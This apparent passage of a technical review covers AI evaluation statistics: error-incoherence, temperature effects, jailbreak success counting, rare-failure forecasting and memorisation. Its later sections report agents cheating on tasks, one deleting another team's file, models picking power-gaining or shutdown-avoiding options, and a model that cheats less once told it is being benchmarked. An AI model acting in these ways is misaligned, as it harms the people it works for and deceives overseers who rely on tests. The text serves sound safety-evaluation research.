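The Brier score gives the simplest version. Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly with probability p, and each sampled answer is scored as (1, 0) or (0, 1). The expected error is 2(1 − p), which is the sum of squared bias, 2(1 − p)², and variance, 2p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to error is p. This ratio is 0.9 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.1 for one that is wrong 90% of the time, although both give their usual answer equally often.

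The main results use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, with a geometric mean of the samples as the average prediction. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that when each sample is a single letter, this version is close to a simple ratio:

error-incoherence ≈ samples that differ from the model's most common answer / wrong samples

If the most common answer to a question is right, the ratio for that question is about 1, even if the model is rarely wrong. Graham and colleagues ran the released code on invented sets of nine answers. A set with eight right answers and one wrong one scored 1.000, and a set with the same wrong answer eight times and one right answer scored 0.125. A set with three options chosen three times each, as random guessing might produce, scored 0.940. By this measure, random guessing is slightly less incoherent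 than being right eight times out of nine.

### Results for larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, collecting at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included MMLU, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, software repairs from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. Their most consistent finding was that variance accounted for a larger share of error when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

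The results for size were mixed. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by difficulty, using the length of the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning as the measure. Accuracy rose with size in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and stayed flat or rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe this last trend as noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in every group, while variance shrank more slowly on the harder questions. Error-incoherence also rose with size on the hardest MMLU questions for Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3 models.

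Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in a synthetic experiment, where they trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain the result. The variation came from 4,096 different starting points.

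Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue an unintended goal. Their summary for a general audience gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly specified training goals, which a model could still pursue consistently.

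### The effect of spread

Sharpening alone can change error-incoherence. For example, a model might answer one two-option question correctly with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/3 changes these probabilities to 0.77 and 0.07.

| | Original | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a wrong answer | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Error-incoherence, Brier version | 0.41 | 0.21 |
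| Error-incoherence, KL version | 0.64 | 0.26 |

The average error barely changes, but the Brier version of error-incoherence falls by half and the KL version falls by more than half. An evaluator comparing the two models could conclude that the second's errors are more systematic, even though both models prefer the same answers.

With other questions, sharpening can raise the Brier version. If the probabilities of the right answers are 0.6 and 0.9, it rises from 0.66 to 0.77, because most of the remaining error comes from a question that the model usually gets right. The KL version cannot rise in this way. By the ratio above, sharpening reduces the number of samples that differ from the usual answer, and it makes the model more consistently wrong wherever its usual answer is wrong.

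Greater sharpness in the larger models would have lowered the measure, so it cannot by itself explain the rise on the hardest questions, and it could have hidden a steeper one. Either the larger models' answers were more spread out, or their usual answers were right more often.

Hägele and colleagues show directly that error-incoherence depends on the spread of a model's answers. They drew 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias in the Brier version stayed the same, so error-incoherence dropped. If bias and variance start out equal, averaging four answers lowers error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2 without any change to the model.

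### Temperature, examples and stated probabilities

Hägele and colleagues sampled Qwen3 at its recommended settings (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20). They did not repeat the tests at other temperatures, so their experiments do not show how much the size trend depends on temperature.

The 30 samples for each MMLU question also came from different prompts, with three answers drawn for each of ten sets of worked examples. A model that always answers A after five of these sets and always B after the other five would have high variance at any temperature. The measured variance therefore combines the spread of the model's outputs under a fixed prompt with its sensitivity to the examples. Hägele and colleagues checked the two separately on GPQA by counting the questions where the answer changed at least once on resampling and those where the majority answer changed with the examples. Both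 kinds of change were common, but the counts do not show how much each contributed to error-incoherence.

For the commercial models, the main results use a different format, in which each reply states a probability for every option. This format can make the measure count a model's uncertainty as bias instead of variance. A model that always gives the right option 60% and the wrong one 40% has no variance, so all its error counts as bias. If it instead chose a letter at random with the same probabilities, the KL version would count nearly all its error as variance. Hägele and colleagues report qualitatively the same behaviour with both formats, which suggests that the effect of reasoning length does not depend on the format. This check does not cover the comparison of open models by size, which used sampled letters.

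Unreadable replies also complicate the results for Gemma 3 and Llama 3, because the researchers replaced them with equal probabilities for all the options. Under the KL version, such a reply to a four-option question counts as 1.4 units of error, whereas a wrong letter counts as about 27.6 because the researchers add a constant of 10^-12 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A model that often fails to give a readable answer can therefore seem to make much smaller errors than one that answers wrongly.

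### Fewer changes of answer, but a larger share of the error

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data with four other measures: answer entropy, how often two samples disagree, how often a sample differs from the model's usual answer, and how often a model fails a question that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The result was the same on GPQA. However, error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest.

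A hypothetical test of ten two-option questions shows how both can be true. On each question, the small model gives its usual answer 80% of the time, and the large model does so 90% of the time. The small model's usual answer is right on four questions, and the large model's is right on nine.

| Model | Samples that differ from the usual answer | Wrong samples | Error-incoherence, KL | Error-incoherence, Brier |
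|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 56% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Large | 10% | 18% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Large, at T = 1.6 | 20% | 26% | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The large model changes its answer half as often as the small model, but its error-incoherence is higher because it avoids most of the consistent mistakes. The last row shows the large model at a temperature high enough to make its answers as spread out as the small model's. The gap in error-incoherence is wider there, so it comes from the large model's better choice of answers. The reanalysis suggests the same explanation for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Their larger models changed answers less often, so error-incoherence could rise only because the rate of wrong answers fell even faster.

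For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the evidence points the other way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times each on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models ran at their default settings, so temperature did not have the same effect on every model.

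Their measure of consistent outcomes also depends on accuracy, even though it does not divide by the error. For a task that an agent completes with probability p, it is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails scores 1 for consistency. The score falls to 0 at a success rate of 50% and rises back to 0.64 at 90%. A small model could therefore look more consistent just because it fails reliably. This may not explain the whole pattern, since Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether agents took similar actions and used similar amounts of computation.

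### Objections and replies

Critics objected first to the word "coherence". The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence", which readers could take to mean confused reasoning or an inability to stick to a plan. A member of the team conceded that the term had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Hägele and colleagues later renamed the measure "error-incoherence" and revised their summary, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

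*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that error-incoherence would be uninformative even if it rose with model size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, although it hardly ever fails. A broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this measure. One of the researchers replied that the first model would still be better than one with systematic errors, because its errors would not add up to one goal across many runs.

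The reply is reasonable when two models have the same total error, but the totals usually differ. A model with an error of 0.5 and an error-incoherence of 0.8 has 0.10 of systematic error, while one with an error of 0.1 and an error-incoherence of 0.5 has 0.05. A larger share of the first model's error is random, but it still makes twice as much systematic error as the second. Anyone worried about consistent misbehaviour needs to know the amount of systematic error as well as its share of the total.

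Bias on these tests is also weak evidence of a misaligned goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception. A member of Hägele and colleagues' team pointed out that a model that deceives its developers would have high bias under the group's framework. That is true only if the test catches the deception, because a model that behaved well during testing and pursued its own goal afterwards would show little bias in the test.

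Hägele and colleagues show Sonnet 4 switching between two answers about being disconnected, in an example chosen for its high variance. Graham and colleagues note that a model's answers may vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. To avoid both problems, they wrote 175 questions, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers, and had another model sort 20 replies to each into incompatible positions. Replies from 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, compared with about 2.4 for a version of GPT-4.1 trained on other researchers' data to write insecure code. Graham and colleagues do not take the low scores as proof that the commercial models are coherent, because they designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions.

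Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain some of the link between reasoning length and inconsistency. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter replies to the same question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. This control helps, but it doesn't rule out other effects of the questions themselves. For some questions, a long argument may be able to make several answers plausible, while a short argument can do so for only one. The pattern would then come from the questions.

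Models can make consistent mistakes on harder tasks. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models attempted 200 questions. On the hardest questions, the models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the grader marked 52 of those wrong. A high error rate is expected here, because the "hard" questions were the ones the models mostly got wrong. Some of the 52 were grading errors, but about 70% were confident mistakes.

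Errors in the answer key can also look like bias, and Hägele and colleagues assume the key has none. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on 98 questions, and the key is wrong on two others that the model always answers correctly. The KL version of its error-incoherence is 0.33, but would be about 1 with a correct key. As models improve, errors in the key make up more of their apparent error, which might contribute to the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions. Nobody has tested this on the Qwen3 results.

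Variance can have several causes. The post *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that some agents lose track of information they saw earlier, others never look for information they need, and a few weigh their values wrongly. Repeating the relevant information just before the decision would test for the first cause, but the post does not report such an experiment.

### Separating size from spread

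An evaluator could do a first check using the data behind *The Hot Mess of AI*, without new samples. They could raise each model's observed answer frequencies to a power and rescale them to sum to one, choosing the power so that all sizes had the same average answer entropy. This would not work on questions where all 30 answers agree, because answers that never appeared would still have a frequency of zero.

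A proper experiment would use several sizes of one model family with the same post-training. The evaluator would give every model the same fixed prompt for each question, draw several hundred answers at each of several temperatures, and check the answer key by hand. The evaluator would use half of the questions to find the temperature at which each model's average answer entropy matched that of the smallest model, and the other half to measure how bias, variance and error-incoherence changed with size at both the matched and the recommended temperatures. Difficulty ratings would have to come from people or models outside the test.

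If the size trend disappeared at the matched temperatures, differences in spread would be enough to explain it. If it persisted or grew, as in the invented test above, the cause would be a change in which answers the models prefer. Repeating the test with several sets of worked examples, and separating the variance within each set from the variance between sets, would show whether larger models are also less sensitive to the prompt.

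## Whether a low rate in testing shows that a behaviour is rare

A model that answers the same prompt differently each time can behave well throughout a short test and badly later, so a low failure rate over a few samples doesn't show that failures will be rare across millions of uses. Differences in output entropy make comparing models even harder, because a lower-entropy model can fail less often than another in a small test but almost as often in wide use.

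### From a few samples to many uses

The formula for pass@k also applies to failures. A behaviour with probability p on each independent use has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of happening at least once in n uses. If p is 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 samples has a 1% chance of revealing the behaviour, but a million uses will almost certainly produce it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* warns that, for this reason, events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent after release.

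The formula assumes the same p on every use, but real failure rates vary between prompts. Suppose a tester tries two models on 100 prompts. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt. The second always fails on one prompt and never on the others.

| | First model | Second model | Formula with the average p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% | |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 100 attempts each | 63% | 1% | 63% |
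| Chance of at least one failure in one attempt at every prompt | 63% | 100% | 63% |

For the second model, the formula greatly overstates how many prompts will eventually cause a failure, and understates the chance of a failure somewhere in the set. The average is accurate if each use draws a new prompt at random from the same population. But people often repeat a request, and someone who wants a harmful reply has good reason to do so. A small test can also miss the few prompts that account for most of the average.

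### One response or the best of 392

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two methods for getting Llama 2 13B Chat to comply with harmful requests. The reported success rates were 0.89 and 0.31. For the first method, the original researchers had collected 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they had judged a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two rates do not show which method works better.

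Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how sampling settings affect the two ways of counting. They gave 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Llama 2 chat model and drew 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings. The single-response success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

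The two rates diverged because a higher temperature spread the successes over more requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. For example, at a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests might always succeed and the other 80 never succeed. At a higher temperature, those 20 might succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 might succeed 5% of the time. The single-response rate is 0.20 in both cases, but the best-of-49 rate rises from 0.20 to 0.94.

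Repeated sampling alone can produce a high success rate. An earlier study reported a success rate of 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat on 160 unmodified requests, with one response to each. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each request at a high temperature and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The most successful of the earlier study's 17 specialised methods scored 88% with about 50 attempts. The 83% and 88% figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judging models.

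A judging model's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 49 harmless responses 39% of the time. Its error rates can also differ between the models being tested. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge raises more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second.

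### Temperature zero and single samples

In other models, the single-response rate can rise with temperature. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often an Olmo 3 model gave unsafe responses to two sets of prompts. Up to T = 1, the rate stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% on the first set and between 5.2% and 6.4% on the second. At T = 1.3, the rates rose to 8.3% and 14.1%, respectively. At T = 1.6, the model stopped fulfilling requests on the first set because its text had degenerated. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that the rate generally rose with temperature, and rose sharply above T = 0.8 on one benchmark.

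Some evaluators avoid the problem by testing at temperature zero. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) tests 18 models this way to separate each model's decision from "sampling noise". It cites the study behind the 0.89 figure as evidence that sampling settings alone can move a model's safety rate from near zero to over 95%. The rerun by Chouldechova and colleagues partly contradicts that evidence, because most of the increase they observed came from counting the best of many responses.

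As in the unlearning tests described earlier, greedy decoding can miss harmful replies that sampling would reveal. Its results can also vary between runs. When the Olmo researchers ran the same greedy test twice, only 63% of responses on the first set of prompts matched exactly, and the unsafe rate was 3.9% in one run and 3.0% in the other.

Repeated runs at temperature 0 can reveal failures that a single run misses. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% at that setting, and warns against relying on three or fewer samples. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. In that study, the flip rate, a measure of switches between refusing and complying, was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

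### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Testers can learn more from each prompt by estimating its failure probability than by recording whether one response failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability. If prompt i has probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure in a single attempt at each of n prompts is

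1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

This formula needs no average, but it does need the probabilities for prompts that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues estimate the highest of these from a smaller test:

1. Measure p for each test prompt, either by computing the probability of a particular harmful text or by sampling many responses.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
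3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one calculate the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the expected number of uses, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of a few standard patterns. The relation in step 4 is close to linear for one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The table shows an invented forecast from a test of 1,000 prompts. The last column is for a sharpened copy of the model, assuming that each prompt has one harmful reply and one refusal.

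| Number of prompts | Score | Highest p | Highest p for a copy sharpened as by T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.83 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.14 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

In a test of 1,000 prompts, the sharpened copy seems 100 times safer on the riskiest prompt. At 100,000 prompts, the difference is less than a factor of two. Sharpening mostly delays the failures here, because the copy needs about ten times as many prompts to reach the same probability of failure. A small test can therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit of a sharper distribution.

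#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Accuracy improved with more data, reaching 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000.

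The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the earlier 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

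Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. For questions on which no test prompt had pushed the probability of such a choice above 0.5, forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.14.

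#### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. This may not hold, because people may start using a model for new purposes, and attackers change their prompts in response to what works. The method also assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase that always triggers a failure. About 90% of tests with 1,000 prompts would include no such prompt, so their ten highest scores would not reflect the failure.

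The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Real services handle billions of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to extend that far, but checking this directly would be too expensive. The forecast also applies only to the sampling settings at which the tester measured the probabilities, as the sharpened copy in the table shows.

### Probabilities too small to observe

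*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* studies how often a random input makes a model produce a particular token under greedy decoding. The output for any one input has zero entropy, so a token is rare only if the inputs that produce it are rare. A model that always gives the same reply to a given prompt can therefore still have rare failures.

The experiments used very small models with one, two or four layers. The researchers ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, which is too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens once.

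One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target token more common, then corrects for the change:

estimate = average of [p(input) / q(input)] × (1 if the target appears, otherwise 0)

Here p is an input's original probability and q is its probability under the new distribution. If an input that triggers the target has a p of one in a million and a q of one in a hundred, each appearance counts as p/q, or 0.0001. It should appear about 100 times in 10,000 samples, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million.

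The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the numbers inside the model just before it outputs a token. The best version splits these numbers into two parts for each input, one of which points towards the target token, and recombines the parts from different inputs as if they were independent. It can form about 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 inputs and calculate what share would produce the target, without needing to find an actual input that does.

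Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero when it finds no triggering input. The study corrected the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that real evaluators would not know those probabilities. They propose a score that accepts zero estimates and lets the evaluator decide how heavily to penalise underestimates.

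Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, such as splitting a one-in-a-million chance into six successive one-in-ten chances. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised roughly equally, their method beat the best earlier one on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. The best method therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would do more harm.

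Newer papers apply related ideas to whole replies. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but repeatedly redirect sampling towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the rare behaviour. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety tasks, including with modern large models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses reweighted samples to estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a given query.

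### Memorised training text

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, which may include private information or copyrighted work. In the usual test, an evaluator gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the rest exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, instead calculate the probability that sampling would produce the exact continuation.

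In one example, a 12-billion-parameter model ranked the correct token second at one of 50 positions. Greedy decoding chose another token there and never returned to the original text. Under sampling, the whole continuation had a probability of 16.2%, so producing it would take about six attempts on average, and 14 attempts would give a 90% chance of producing it at least once.

Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection in the models' training data. They gave each model 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50, sampling at T = 1 from the 40 most likely tokens at each position. The second column of figures gives the share of passages that would appear in the output with enough attempts.

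| Model | Greedy decoding | Sampling, maximum | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.30% | 9.04% | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% | 13.0 | 5.2 |

Hayes and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding underestimates memorisation more in larger models. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio of the sampling rate to the greedy rate is smaller for the larger model. The larger model reproduces 2.4 times as many passages as the smaller one under greedy decoding, but only 1.8 times as many under sampling. The greedy test therefore understates how much both models memorised and overstates the relative effect of size.

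The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. Pythia 1B reproduced more passages than the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but fewer under sampling, regardless of the number of attempts or the required chance of success. The greedy rate can exceed the rate users would see if they sampled only a few times. For Pythia 2.8B, sampling needed more than 17 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate when Hayes and colleagues required a 50% chance of reproducing each passage, and more than 169 when they required a 99.9% chance.

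Later studies, including *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), have adopted probability-based tests. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that greedy tests miss large amounts of memorised text. But a model can also produce a training passage because the passage is predictable. To separate prediction from memorisation, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares training passages with similar passages outside the model's training data.

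Short passages are poor evidence of memorisation, because a model can sometimes predict them without having seen them. Under greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.5% of ten-token continuations from Wikipedia articles in its training data. It reproduced comparable continuations from articles outside that data about 24% as often, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was prediction.

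For longer passages, even a tiny probability can be evidence of memorisation. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on 50-token continuations from books, the thresholds for inferring memorisation ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21. Someone making a billion attempts every second for a century would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing a passage with probability 10^-21. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling memorised text "extractable" only if the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

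### Cheating rates in December 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports results from the test, including the Claude and Grok results below.

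| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. On the tracker's front page, Gray Swan explains how it counts cheating but gives no temperature, top-p or other sampling setting.

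Differences in spread could affect some of these comparisons. Suppose an agent could either cheat or behave honestly, and cheated 8.0% of the time in every scenario, as Gemini 4 Neon does on average. Sharpening equivalent to T = 0.5 would lower its rate to 0.75%, almost the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. The same sharpening would raise Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate from 62.8% to 74%, so it could not bring Flash's rate close to Astra's. Real agents take many steps and their rates differ between scenarios, so this calculation shows only which gaps spread could plausibly explain, not that spread caused them.

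An average of 0.8% also doesn't show how often a particular user would see cheating. Astra might cheat 0.8% of the time in all 25 scenarios, or 20% of the time in one and never in the others. If each scenario were run 100 times, cheating would appear at least once in about 14 of the 25 scenarios in the first case, but in only one in the second.

Gray Swan's public competitions, in which people try to make models misbehave, show how unevenly successes can be distributed. By Gray Swan's count, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The average participant made over 1,200 attempts, but only 26% of participants ever succeeded. Some people probably made very few attempts, and success also depended on the person's skill and the model they faced.

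A behaviour can also be rare in testing because the model recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that added a sentence telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task. If a model does behave better when it recognises a test, the test prompts no longer represent ordinary use, and a forecast based on them will be too low however many samples it includes.

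### Deployment settings and the tail

The main argument for testing at deployment settings is that they determine what users receive. If a company serves a model at one fixed temperature, a failure that appears only at a much higher temperature will not affect its customers. High temperatures can also produce nonsense, as they did with Olmo 3. A passage with a probability of 10^-21 may matter for deciding what a model memorised, but nobody will obtain it by sampling.

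The argument for measuring the tail is that deployment involves far more attempts than any test. A failure rate of 0.01% is low for one conversation, but produces about 100 failures in a million conversations. Developers also sometimes change a model's default settings, and anyone who downloads an open model can choose their own.

An evaluator can satisfy both arguments by estimating how often rare failures occur at the deployment settings. Drawing more samples improves the estimate without changing the probability of a failure, which depends on the settings. The evaluator could sample each prompt a few times, then draw many more responses to the prompts that seem riskiest. If the model is open, the evaluator should repeat this over the range of temperatures that people are likely to use.

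Sampling at higher temperatures can also help show whether training removed a behaviour or only sharpened the distribution. In the earlier example, where the probability of a harmful reply fell from 1% to 0.01%, raising the temperature would restore the original rate. This would matter to a developer who plans to train the model further, even if current users never see the higher rate.

An evaluator comparing models should use the same number of attempts per prompt and publish the number of failures for each prompt. Readers could then calculate both the single-response rate and the chance of at least one failure in several attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because earlier researchers' logs were not detailed enough to separate these two measures.
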